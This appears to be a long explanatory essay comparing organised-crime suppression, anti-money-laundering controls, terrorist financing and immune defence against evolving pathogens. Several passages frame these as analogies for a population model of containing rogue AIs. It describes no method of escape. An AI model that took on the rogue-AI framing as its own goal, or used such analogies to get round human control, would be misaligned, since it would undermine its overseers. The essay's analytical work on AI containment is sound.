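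Comparing two places that differ in so many other ways cannot establish the theory. In Rio, the programme's success then created demand for it in more neighbourhoods. InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers crime in Latin America, reports that this stretched police too thin and violence returned. Politicians are also reluctant to adopt a policy that looks soft on drug dealers.

The state also needs to know who was responsible for an attack. Some Mexican traffickers commit violence on a rival's territory so that the police will go after the rival. Police reward this tactic if they crack down on the nearest cartel or on all of them. The approach also has a narrower target than it may appear, because fights among cartels account for about 88% of Mexico's drug-related killings.

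### Italy against Cosa Nostra

Until 1982 Italian law had no specific offence of belonging to a mafia. In April of that year Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia, killed Pio La Torre, a member of parliament who had proposed creating one. In September Cosa Nostra killed Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the general whom the government had sent to Palermo to fight it. Ten days later parliament passed La Torre's law, which made membership of a mafia-type association a crime and let courts confiscate wealth that suspects could not show they had acquired legally.

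Investigating magistrates in Palermo began to work as a pool and shared their files, so that a magistrate's knowledge would not be lost if he was killed. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a prominent mafioso extradited from Brazil, began to talk to Giovanni Falcone, a member of the pool. Buscetta's rivals had murdered two of his sons and several other relatives. His account of Cosa Nostra's ranks, rules and governing commission helped prosecutors hold its leaders responsible for murders that others had carried out.

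The mass trial opened in February 1986 with about 475 defendants, in a fortified courtroom built for it. The court convicted more than 300 of them in December 1987, and Italy's highest court upheld the main findings in January 1992. Cosa Nostra then attacked the state, killing Falcone that May and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July. Its bombs in Florence and Milan killed ten people in 1993.

The Italian government sent soldiers to Sicily, isolated mafia bosses in prison and strengthened the incentives for members to testify. Italy had already offered shorter sentences to terrorists who repented, and Jones and Libicki report that 389 had done so by 1989. A 1991 law gave mafia witnesses formal protection, and by the mid-1990s more than a thousand members of Italy's mafias were cooperating. Police caught Cosa Nostra's leader, Salvatore Riina, in January 1993.

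Riina's eventual successor, Bernardo Provenzano, largely gave up attacks on the state and told his followers to keep a low profile. Lessing's theory predicts this switch from fighting to hiding when violence brings much heavier repression. An explanation less flattering to the state is that senior police officers negotiated with the bosses for an end to the bombings. Prosecutors accused officers of doing so, but Italy's highest court cleared them in 2023.

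Italy as a whole had about 1,900 homicides in 1991 and fewer than 350 a year by the early 2020s. Non-mafia murders fell too, so the mafia campaign explains only part of the decline. Cosa Nostra still extorts businesses and sells drugs, and in 2018 police broke up an attempt to re-establish its commission. The 'Ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria, has overtaken Cosa Nostra as Italy's most powerful criminal organisation. It recruits largely within families, and far fewer of its members have turned informer.

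### The operation against LockBit

LockBit supplied other criminals, known as affiliates, with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. LockBit kept 20% of each ransom and the affiliate took the rest. Trend Micro, a security company, estimated that LockBit was responsible for 25–33% of ransomware attacks in 2023.

Britain's National Crime Agency investigated LockBit in secret with the FBI and partners from nine other countries. In February 2024 they seized its website and its tool for stealing data, and took down 28 of its affiliates' servers. Police Professional's *NCA leads global operation to disrupt 'world's most harmful cybercrime group'* also reports two arrests, in Poland and Ukraine, and the freezing of more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The agency obtained LockBit's source code and over 1,000 decryption keys that could help victims recover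 their files.

The operation also damaged LockBit's reputation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the seized servers still held data from companies that had paid to have it deleted, so future victims had less reason to pay. Affiliates also had to assume that the police knew who they were.

The takedown badly weakened LockBit but did not eliminate it. The group had a new website running within days. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader and imposed sanctions on him, but they could not arrest him in Russia. A year after the takedown, Computer Weekly reported that affiliates had moved to other ransomware schemes or gone independent. LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025, and the security company Check Point soon identified new victims.

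Ransom payments fell after the operation. Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) describes official American figures in which reported payments rose by 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell in 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put worldwide payments at about $1.25 billion for 2023. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the company's current estimates as $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. The 2025 total may exceed $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments, so the decline may have stopped after one year.

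LockBit's losses probably account for only part of the 2024 fall in ransom payments. US prosecutors attributed at least $500 million in ransoms to it over about four years, an average of $125 million a year, while worldwide payments fell by around $360 million. BlackCat, another large ransomware group, also collapsed in early 2024 after an FBI operation against it.

Ransomware attacks have increased even as total payments have fallen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the number of victims rose by half in 2025, while the share who paid dropped from 63% to 29%. Combined with the 8% fall in payments, these figures imply that about 31% fewer victims paid and that the average payment rose by about a third. The victim count relies on attackers' own claims, which they may exaggerate. Even so, ransomware groups now seem to earn less per attack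 and to attack more often, and a hospital that refuses to pay still loses the use of its computers.

### What the successes have in common

The Italian state was always far stronger than Cosa Nostra, but it could not use that strength until it knew who the members were. Buscetta supplied much of that knowledge. The police who dismantled LockBit's systems got similar knowledge by secretly accessing them. Members of the 'Ndrangheta talked less to the authorities, which may partly explain why it did better than Cosa Nostra.

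People inside a group are more likely to talk if they believe the state will protect them and shorten their sentences. Italy made that offer credible by keeping it for years. LockBit's affiliates had an easier way out because they could take their skills to another gang, and many did.

Cooperation between countries widened the reach of both campaigns. Brazil handed over Buscetta, who also testified against mafia drug traffickers in New York. But the campaign against LockBit did not extend into Russia, and the group's alleged leader stayed free.

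Persistence mattered as well. In 2023, more than forty years after La Torre's law, police arrested Matteo Messina Denaro, the last fugitive boss behind the 1992–93 attacks. Rio's programme, by contrast, began to fail within a decade.

These conditions come from a handful of cases studied here because they went fairly well. Campaigns that failed may also have had informers and foreign help, so we can't tell from these cases how much each condition contributed. Of the methods described here, only focused deterrence is supported by randomized evidence, which comes from street crime in cities where the police were already in control.

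## Does cutting off money work against criminals and terrorists?

Police can arrest a criminal group's members or go after its money. The second approach is a form of resource denial, which means weakening an adversary by cutting off money, equipment or services instead of attacking it directly. In the population model, this lowers the replication rate, because a group with less money can recruit and equip fewer people. It can also raise the removal rate, because payment records lead investigators to the people who paid.

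### How money laundering and terrorist financing work

Criminals launder money to hide where it came from, usually in stages called placement, layering and integration. Suppose a drug wholesaler has $500,000 in small notes. Placement gets the cash into the financial system, for example as small deposits or fake earnings from a car wash. In layering, the wholesaler moves the money through a chain of accounts and companies, often in several countries, so that investigators can't trace it. Integration brings it back in a form that looks legal, such as business profits or a loan from a company the wholesaler secretly owns.

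Small dealers have less need to launder money, because they spend much of their income on food and rent. *Estimating illicit financial flows* (2011), a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, put the share of cocaine profits available for laundering at 92% for wholesalers and 46% for retail dealers. Controls on laundering therefore matter more to large operators.

Terrorist financing often works in the opposite direction from money laundering. The money may start out clean, as wages or a gift to a charity, and only its purpose is criminal. In such cases, a bank that checks only where the money came from will find nothing wrong. The sums are also small relative to other illicit funds. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that $3.1 trillion in illicit funds moved through the financial system in 2023, of which about $11.5 billion, or less than 0.4%, financed terrorism.

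### The controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, writes the anti-money-laundering (AML) standards that most countries have adopted. Banks do much of the work of applying them. Customer due diligence requires a bank or other provider to identify its customer and anyone behind the customer, such as the people who own or control a company.

The bank then monitors the account. If the activity does not fit what it knows about the customer, it sends a suspicious activity report to a government agency. American institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the US Treasury.

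Governments and the United Nations also publish sanctions lists of people and organisations whose assets banks must freeze. A list can stop only those a government has already identified, and they can try to use an associate's account. Another rule requires transfers to identify the sender, so the receiving bank can check the name against the lists and police can later trace the money.

Courts can also confiscate the proceeds of crime. Police usually freeze the assets first, so the owner cannot move them before the case ends.

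Making banks enforce the law creates a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Virtually every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for money laundering violations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Studies suggest that these fines have had, if anything, a positive effect on share prices. Some penalties are severe, though. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. Regulators also capped its assets, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

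### How much money states intercept

Three widely cited estimates compare how much money states take from criminals with how much criminals make or launder. They come from UNODC, Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) and Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's figures.

| Estimate | Criminal money per year | Taken by states per year | Share |
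|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC, world, 2009 | $1.6 trillion laundered | $3.1 billion seized | 0.2% |
| Europol, EU, 2010–14 | €110 billion earned | €2.4 billion frozen | 2.2% |
| Europol, EU, 2010–14 | €110 billion earned | €1.2 billion confiscated | 1.1% |
| Pol, world | $3 trillion earned | $3 billion intercepted | 0.1% |

UNODC's researchers combined earlier studies, rather than measuring laundering directly, to estimate that criminals launder about 2.7% of world output, with a range of 2.1% to 4%. The seizure figure comes from US government data, which recorded seizures in 38 of the 62 countries covered, with more than 80% of the money seized in North America. Later estimates are not always independent of UNODC's. Fracassi and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of $2.7 trillion laundered, which is also 2.7% of world output, so it probably applies the same percentage to an updated figure for output.

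To estimate how much criminal money is confiscated across the EU, Europol surveyed the national offices that recover criminal assets. It left out the highest and lowest values, compared the average of the rest with the average size of the responding countries' economies, and applied that ratio to the whole EU. This was meant to be conservative, but in every year from 2010 to 2014, one office reported confiscating more than €1.4 billion, which is above Europol's estimate for the entire EU. The largest figures may be inflated, because some offices reported accumulated totals instead of annual amounts. If they were annual, the top office each year would have confiscated about 2% of the EU's criminal income on average. The true share for the whole EU could therefore be at least twice what Europol estimated, but it would still be small.

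Pol also compared the money recovered with what banks and other businesses spend on following the rules, which he put at more than $300 billion a year. By that measure, the controls cost a hundred times what they recover. Pol acknowledged that his approach was rough. The comparison also leaves out any crime that the controls prevent.

### What seizure rates leave out

Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the available data cannot show whether the anti-money-laundering (AML) system works. There are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, or of most of the harms that the controls are supposed to reduce, so nobody can check whether either has fallen. A seizure rate measures how much criminal money is seized, but not how many frauds people never attempted because they had no safe way to collect the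 proceeds. A rate of 0.2% is therefore possible whether the controls deter almost nothing or a great deal.

A high seizure rate doesn't prove success either. UNODC contrasted the 0.2% rate for money with over 40% for cocaine, and asked whether launderers are that much smarter than traffickers or something is wrong with the controls. But traffickers still sold about $85 billion of cocaine in 2009, and it cost only about $1 billion to produce. If police seize 40% of shipments, a trafficker has to send about 1.7 kilograms for each kilogram that arrives, and the extra cocaine is cheap to make. Seized profits are harder to replace because the trafficker loses their full value.

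The price criminals pay to launder money may be a better measure of how well financial controls work than the amount seized. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money, describes traffickers who paid about 15% to move the proceeds of cocaine sales from the Netherlands to Colombia, when a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%. The controls acted like a tax of more than 14% on those proceeds. That is a substantial burden, but the figure comes from one route and may not be typical.

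Traffickers can pay such a tax and carry on. In a study of the market for laundering services, Ferwerda found that prices are relatively high because launderers often have local monopolies and customers have trouble finding alternatives. Demand falls little when prices rise, because criminals eventually need to launder their money to spend it. Higher prices therefore move profit from traffickers to launderers without stopping much laundering.

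The newest full review of the evidence, Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Laundering may have been expensive for a long time without becoming more so as governments added rules.

One reason is that criminals tend to switch to other methods of laundering money when governments act against one, as the FATF observed in 2006 (cited in Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2024). Peri gave an example to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). A gang that bought every restaurant in the city would probably attract an audit, but one that bought a few restaurants, florists and car dealerships would be harder to notice.

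Nazzari and Reuter did find that the system helps police. American investigators use suspicious activity reports to add details or corroboration to cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums. The main benefit of the controls may therefore be the information they give police, which Italy had long lacked against Cosa Nostra.

### Buying a company that nobody can trace

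The best direct test of customer due diligence concerns shell companies, which have no real business and exist to hold money or property. Criminals can hide behind these companies, so international rules require the firms that sell them to collect identity documents. To test whether sellers comply, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted a company and preferred confidentiality. They used 21 invented identities, and some of the customers resembled corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorism (Global Anticorruption Blog, *Global Shell Games*, 2014).

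In 48% of replies, the providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Some may have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. But a criminal can write to many providers and needs only one of them to be careless. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of requiring no documents, a customer who gets five replies has a 71% chance of at least one such offer. Identity checks for buyers of computing power would have the same weakness if some sellers ignored them.

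Rich countries had pushed hardest for the rules, but providers there were often careless. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries. The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

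### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency lets criminals send money without a bank. Governments have responded by extending the banking rules to exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In June 2025 the FATF reported that 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing laws requiring the sender's identity to accompany cryptocurrency transfers. Its assessors rated only 40 of 138 jurisdictions as largely compliant with its wider standards for cryptocurrency.

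Chainalysis reported in January 2026 that illicit addresses had received at least $154 billion in cryptocurrency during 2025, about 2.6 times as much as in 2024. Most of the increase came from sanctioned organisations, especially ones connected with Russia. Excluding them from banks had evidently not stopped them from moving money. Still, illicit transfers made up less than 1% of the cryptocurrency activity that Chainalysis tracked. Many cryptocurrencies also keep a permanent public record of every transfer, so investigators can trace payments in a way they cannot with cash.

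### Cheap attacks and expensive organisations

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry. The hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names, and their transactions did not stand out among the billions of dollars that banks handled each day.

The Commission also cited a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda as a whole spent about $30 million a year before the attacks. If a group has an income R, an attack costs c and the state cuts off a share x of the income, the group can still afford one attack as long as

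(1 − x)R ≥ c

With R at $30 million and c at $500,000, the state would have had to cut off more than 98% of al-Qaeda's income to make the attack unaffordable. A 90% cut would have left $3 million, enough for six attacks on that scale, but it would have forced al-Qaeda to give up most of its other spending, including training camps and an estimated $10–20 million a year for the Taliban, who sheltered it.

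Later attacks have mostly been far cheaper. *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe* (Emilie Oftedal, 2015) examined 40 cells that plotted attacks in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and estimated that three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Members commonly used their own wages and savings, about half of the cells financed themselves entirely, and only one in four received money from an international terrorist organisation. A plot can therefore go ahead on an amount that many employed people could save or borrow. The study does not measure how many plots the controls prevented, because cells that gave up early for lack of money may never have come to anyone's attention.

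Islamic State, by contrast, needed a steady income, because at its height it governed cities and paid a large army. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, at King's College London, estimated in *Caliphate in Decline* (2017) that the group's revenue fell from as much as $1.9 billion in 2014 to at most $870 million in 2016. Much of the money had come from taxes, oil and confiscated property. The American-led coalition bombed oil facilities and stores of cash, Iraq stopped paying officials in occupied areas, whose salaries the group had been taxing, and ground forces retook territory where the group had taxed residents. Islamic State halved its fighters' pay in early 2016.

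Soldiers and aircraft caused much of this loss of income, and bank regulation explains little of it. The centre's researchers did not expect the loss to immediately affect Islamic State's ability to carry out attacks abroad. With half its revenue gone, the group could pay far fewer fighters, but it could still easily afford an attack costing $10,000.

Cutting off money therefore limits an organisation's size much more reliably than it prevents individual attacks. That is enough for suppression only if the harm depends mainly on how many members a group can support.

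Financial investigation can work against small groups. According to Levi, police can disrupt the finances of local drug gangs without foreign help or much knowledge of sophisticated laundering. Even when the controls cannot stop a small payment to a terrorist, the record of it may help investigators identify the people involved. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, thought the controls were more likely to produce useful intelligence than to cut off terrorists' funds.

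### Costs to innocent customers

Criminals are rare among bank customers, so even accurate software for detecting them produces many false alarms. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its software flags 90% of the launderers and only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 launderers and 9,990 innocent people, so about 92% of the alarms will be false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the targets are a small minority of the people screened.

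A false alarm can seriously harm the customer. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a retired woman whose bank closed her account after someone used her stolen identity to deposit a $10,000 cheque. She lost access to her social security payments, no other bank in Maryland would take her, and she needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name.

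Banks also turn away whole categories of customers to reduce their risk. Reuter gave Maryland Today the example of a Somali refugee whose bank refuses to send money to his family because it cannot rule out that terrorists will receive it. Entire countries can lose access to finance in the same way. According to Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan, which has been unable to meet the FATF's standards, has struggled to get international finance and has received less development aid.

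Shutting people out of banks may make financial controls less effective, because those people may send money through informal networks, where police have fewer records to follow. *Fighting terror with error* (2006) argued that badly designed rules on informal transfers undermine both security and crime control.

Banks have little reason to correct the imbalance. A bank that keeps a money launderer as a customer risks a large fine, while one that closes an innocent person's account usually loses only that person's business.

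## How does an immune system hold off pathogens that evolve faster than the body?

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in ideal laboratory conditions, but inside a body it divides perhaps once every 10 to 40 hours. At one division every 20 hours, it goes through about 11,000 generations in a single human generation of roughly 25 years. Each bacterial generation is another chance for a mutation that gets past the body's defences. If people could respond only by evolving better genes, they could not keep up.

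Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues compare immune systems with computer security in *Challenges in cybersecurity*. They treat fast-evolving pathogens as one case of a general problem of defence, which is that attackers can update their methods far more often than defenders can. The body copes partly by using defences that a small mutation can't defeat, and partly by evolving new ones during the infection.

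### Barriers and innate immunity

Most microbes never start an infection. People avoid many of them because decaying flesh smells foul, and skin and mucous membranes block most of the rest. A barrier does not have to identify a microbe to stop it, so a microbe can't get through by changing its appearance.

Microbes that get through meet innate immunity, which responds in much the same way to every pathogen of a broad type. Its main cells include macrophages, which live in the tissues, and neutrophils, which arrive from the blood within hours. Both swallow and kill microbes.

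The genome fixes the receptors on these cells, so the receptors cannot adapt during an infection. They work because they bind to features that pathogens cannot easily change. One such feature is lipopolysaccharide, a large part of the outer membrane of many bacteria. A bacterium that altered it enough to escape detection would usually damage its own membrane. Good targets like this last a very long time. According to *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (Altan-Bonnet, Mora and Walczak, 2019), innate immunity is largely similar in humans and flies.

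### How adaptive immunity evolves inside the body

Some pathogens hide or lack these features, but humans and other vertebrates also have adaptive immunity, which learns to recognise a particular pathogen. It depends on two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells, together called lymphocytes. B cells produce antibodies, proteins that stick to a pathogen and either block it or mark it for macrophages to eat. Killer T cells destroy infected cells, and helper T cells support B cells.

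Before any infection, each developing lymphocyte randomly assembles its receptor genes, because the human genome has far too few genes to encode a separate receptor for every possible pathogen. The cell joins a few gene segments from a larger set, which allows about a thousand combinations for each of the receptor's two chains. It also adds and deletes DNA letters at random where the segments meet, and this produces most of the variety. *Model for Diversity Analysis of Antigen Receptor Repertoires* (2010) estimates that more than 10¹⁸ T-cell receptors are possible.

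One person has only a tiny fraction of these receptors at any time, and estimates of how many range from about a million to billions. Mora and Walczak (2019), in *How many different clonotypes do immune repertoires contain?*, explain why blood tests cannot determine the number. A typical sample contains a million of a person's roughly 300 billion T cells. They simulated three people with between 700,000 and 16 billion different receptors, and samples of a million cells from each looked much alike. If the true number is a billion, a person has on average only 300 T cells with any given receptor.

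Random assembly inevitably produces some receptors that bind the body's own molecules. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where other cells display fragments of the body's own proteins. About 80% of young T cells don't bind any of these fragments, even weakly. They die, because they probably couldn't bind anything else either. Cells that bind a fragment too strongly also die, since they could later attack healthy tissue. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues put the loss from this second test at 50–80%. B cells go through a similar test in the bone marrow.

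The surviving cells circulate until one meets a molecule that fits its receptor. That cell then multiplies, and its descendants inherit the same receptor. The Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this theory, called clonal selection, in the 1950s. The body doesn't need to keep many cells ready for every possible pathogen, because the few that match an arriving pathogen can multiply.

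B cells then improve the match. About three days after the body encounters a foreign molecule, some of them gather in temporary structures called germinal centres, mostly in the lymph nodes. From about a week into an infection, their receptor genes mutate roughly a million times faster than ordinary DNA. The mutated cells compete to pick up pieces of the pathogen and show them to helper T cells, which give the most successful a survival signal, and the rest die. About 90% of the survivors return for another round of mutation. By the end, the receptors typically bind the pathogen about 1,000 times more strongly than at the start.

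B cells in a germinal centre can divide every 6 to 12 hours, so their receptors evolve on much the same timescale as bacteria, even though the genome that encodes this process changes slowly.

Some of the selected lymphocytes survive for years as memory cells. Textbooks usually put the delay before new antibodies appear at 5–10 days for a first infection and 1–3 days for a repeat. If a pathogen doubled every ten hours unchecked, its numbers would grow about 4,000-fold in five days but only about fivefold in one day. Innate immunity therefore has to limit a new infection for most of the first week.

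Memory can also backfire. After infection with one strain of dengue virus, existing antibodies can prevent the body from making new ones against a second strain, and the second illness is often worse.

### The trade-off between missed infections and autoimmunity

A receptor that binds many different molecules is useful against more pathogens, but it is also more likely to bind the body itself. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues describe a model of this trade-off by Rob de Boer and Alan Perelson. Let p be the chance that a random receptor binds a random molecular fragment, and n the number of different fragments the body itself contains. A receptor is safe if it binds none of them, which has probability

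(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Suppose R safe receptors remain. A fragment of a pathogen escapes all of them with probability m ≈ e^(−pR), so keeping that risk down to m takes R = −ln(m)/p safe receptors. To end up with that many, the body has to generate

R₀ = −ln(m) × e^(pn)/p

The body has to generate the fewest receptors when p = 1/n, and about 37% of them then pass the safety test. If receptors bind twice as many fragments, only 14% pass and the body has to generate 36% more receptors. If they bind half as many, 61% pass, but each detects so little that the body still has to generate 21% more. Measurements suggest that 25–45% of B cells and 20–50% of T cells pass, close to the prediction. However, people have far more receptors in total than the model predicts.

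The model also assumes that the body tests each receptor against all its own fragments, but there isn't time for that. A T cell in the thymus probably encounters a few thousand of them, out of at least 500,000 that cells could display. Many dangerous T cells therefore survive, and the body needs ways to control them later.

As one safeguard, a T cell that binds a fragment normally starts to multiply only if the cell displaying it also provides a second signal, which usually happens after innate receptors have detected a microbe or damaged tissue. Suppose each signal is wrong in one of every 1,000 harmless encounters. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million. However, if each signal detects 90% of real infections, requiring both detects only 81%, so adding a check reduces false alarms but increases missed infections.

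Regulatory T cells provide another safeguard by suppressing other immune cells, for example by competing with activated T cells for the chemical signal those cells need to multiply. AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, reports that Shimon Sakaguchi discovered regulatory T cells in 1995, and that in 2001 Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell identified mutations in the gene *Foxp3* that cause autoimmune disease. The three shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine. Children whose *Foxp3* does not work properly can develop IPEX syndrome, in which the immune system attacks several organs, and can die of it in infancy.

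These safeguards often fail. Eriksson, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026), in *Tissue-specific clustering of genetic correlations across autoimmune diseases*, examined the records of 6.3 million people born in Sweden between 1932 and 1983. By 2013, 11.2% of them had been diagnosed with at least one of 22 autoimmune diseases (15.3% of the women and 7.2% of the men). They cite rates of 10.2% for Britain and 5.5% for Denmark. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* found a rate of 8.6% in Germany in 2022. These studies used different records and lists of diseases, so the gaps between their rates may not reflect real differences in health.

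Such rates do not show that human immune systems are badly tuned. For most of human history a missed infection could easily kill a child, so natural selection favoured sensitive immune systems. Schrom and colleagues point out that hygiene, vaccines and drugs have since reduced the danger from infections more than medicine has reduced that from autoimmunity. A less sensitive immune system might therefore suit people better now.

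### Limiting damage without killing the pathogen

An immune response can also do harm even when it has the right target. Inflammation in the lungs, for example, helps fight an infection there but can make breathing harder. *Disease Tolerance as a Defense Strategy* (Medzhitov, Schneider and Soares, 2012) therefore distinguishes resistance, which reduces the number of pathogens, from tolerance, which reduces the harm done by the pathogens and by the immune response to them. Immunologists usually use "tolerance" to mean that immune cells don't attack the body's own molecules.

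Malaria provides some of the best evidence for tolerance. The parasite bursts red blood cells and releases haemoglobin, which damages organs. The damage is not proportional to the number of parasites, so two animals with equally heavy infections can fare very differently. Mice that carry the human sickle-cell mutation produce more of an enzyme that breaks down a toxic part of haemoglobin, and they survive better even though they have no fewer parasites. In fruit flies with a lethal bacterial infection, a search for mutations that affected survival found as many that altered tolerance as altered resistance.

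In the population model for rogue AIs, resistance corresponds to a higher removal rate, while tolerance reduces the harm each survivor does. Tolerance can therefore limit harm even when the hostile population stays the same size. But a tolerant host can still pass the pathogen to others who cope less well. Tolerance of one pathogen can also weaken resistance to another, as researchers found in mice infected with both malaria and *Salmonella*.

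Organs also differ in how much damage they can take. The liver can lose many cells, since those that remain do the same job and can replace them. The brain cannot easily replace a lost neuron, so damage there can be permanent. The body relies more on keeping harm away from such organs. The skull shields the brain, and a barrier between the blood and the brain keeps most microbes out.

Medical use of these ideas is at an early stage. Gavi's *What if we tolerated diseases* describes a trial of a drug that helps mice survive sepsis, the first human trial to come directly out of this research.

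### Why immune genes differ between people

T cells can detect a fragment of a pathogen only when one of the body's MHC molecules displays it on the surface of a cell. These molecules come in hundreds of versions across the human population, but each person inherits the genes for only a few. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues put the number at six for each of the two main types of MHC molecule, and each version can display about 1% of possible fragments.

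Suppose a viral protein has about 390 possible fragments, and a person's six MHC versions each display 1% of them. That person's killer T cells would be shown about 23 fragments, and a virus with mutations in all 23 could hide the protein from them. But someone with different MHC genes would display a different set of about 23, and the mutations that helped the virus in the first person might even make it easier to detect. If everyone had the same MHC genes, a virus that escaped detection in one person could escape it in everyone. A later section covers whether AI defenders would share flaws in this way.

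MHC diversity protects the population more than any individual. Eriksson and colleagues note that certain MHC variants increase the risk of autoimmune disease, so some people are more prone to illness because of diversity that benefits others.

### Are greater resources enough?

Fruit of Preterition, a blogger who admits to knowing little immunology, argues in *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer* that one optimiser can hold back a faster one by having more resources. An optimiser here is any process, such as natural selection, that produces better and better solutions to a problem.

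The body has the resources to fight pathogens. *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells* (Sender, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a healthy young man weighing 73 kilograms has about 1.8 trillion immune cells, weighing about 1.2 kilograms in total. Lymphocytes make up 40% of the cells but only 15% of their mass. The much larger macrophages make up 10% of the cells and nearly half the mass. The estimates for individual tissues are uncertain, in some cases by a factor of ten.

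Having so many cells allows for a wide variety of receptors, which may also help the body recognise itself. In one theoretical model, T cells respond only when enough different receptors bind the same fragment. Suppose a person has a billion receptors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of binding a given fragment, and the thymus tests each against 1% of the body's own fragments. On average, 10,000 receptors will bind a foreign fragment and 9,900 will bind one of the body's own. Those numbers vary by chance by about 100 either way, so the difference is just large enough to be useful. With 10 million receptors, the averages would be 100 and 99, varying by about 10, and the body could hardly tell foreign fragments from its own.

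However many cells an immune system has, enough of them must be able to recognise the pathogen. Receptor diversity declines with age, and Mora and Walczak cite evidence that a less diverse repertoire may protect less well. The immune system must also stop its cells from attacking the body. Children with IPEX syndrome have plenty of immune cells but lack this control.

The defence also has to adapt quickly. In people with HIV, the virus tends to resist antibodies from earlier in the infection but is vulnerable to antibodies the same person develops later. The immune system keeps producing antibodies that work against older versions of the virus but not the current one, which is one way an infection can persist.

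The immune system also has to target parts of the pathogen that cannot change without harming it. Antibodies against HIV usually bind exposed parts of the virus, which can mutate with little harm to it, because the parts that must stay the same are harder to reach. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues describe simulations of a vaccine containing three variants of an HIV protein that shared one of these fixed parts. When germinal centres encountered all three variants at once, they produced no antibodies that worked against a broad range of strains. When they encountered the variants one after another, they produced such antibodies about 69% of the time, a difference due to the order of exposure rather than the number of B cells. Later experiments in mice also found that vaccination in sequence focused the immune response.

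## Why are some infections never cleared?

More than 90% of adults carry Epstein-Barr virus, which stays in their memory B cells for life. *Maternal–Fetal Implications of Herpes Virus Infection* cites estimates that 3.8 billion people had herpes simplex virus type 1, the usual cause of cold sores, in 2020, and that 520 million had type 2, the usual cause of genital herpes. Healthy people keep these viruses suppressed for decades but never get rid of them. Other pathogens also persist, in several different ways.

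### Silent viruses in nerve cells

Herpes simplex first infects the skin or the lining of the mouth or genitals. It then enters nerve endings and travels along them to the main body of the nerve cell, where it becomes latent. A latent pathogen persists while making little or nothing that the immune system can detect. The virus's DNA stays in the cell's nucleus and produces almost no protein, so the cell has almost no viral fragments to display to T cells. Drugs such as aciclovir can't remove the latent virus either, because they block the copying of viral DNA, and a latent virus isn't copying any.

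The virus occasionally reactivates, returns to the skin and can infect someone else, even without a visible sore. The nerve cells are its reservoir, the place where a latent pathogen survives and from which it can return. In mice, Knickelbein and colleagues (2008) found that killer T cells near infected nerve cells could block reactivation without killing the nerve cells. This spares cells that the body can hardly replace, but it also leaves the virus inside them.

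### A coat that keeps changing

The African trypanosome, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, lives in the blood, where it is fully exposed to antibodies. About ten million copies of a single protein cover its surface. Each parasite has genes for some 2,000 versions of this protein but uses only one at a time, occasionally switching to another at random.

Suppose there are 100 million parasites in the blood and one in 1,000 switches to a new coat each time they divide. By the time antibodies have killed every parasite with the old coat, at least 100,000 with new coats are already multiplying. The body can make antibodies against those too, but this takes days, and some parasites will have switched again by then. Immunologists call this switching antigenic variation. It lets the infection continue, often for months or years, even though antibodies kill the parasites with each old coat.

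### Bacteria behind a wall

When someone inhales tuberculosis (TB) bacteria, macrophages in the lungs swallow them, but some of the bacteria survive inside. More immune cells then gather around the infected macrophages and form a granuloma, a small lump that walls off the bacteria. The granuloma keeps them from spreading, but it can also protect them from immune cells and drugs.

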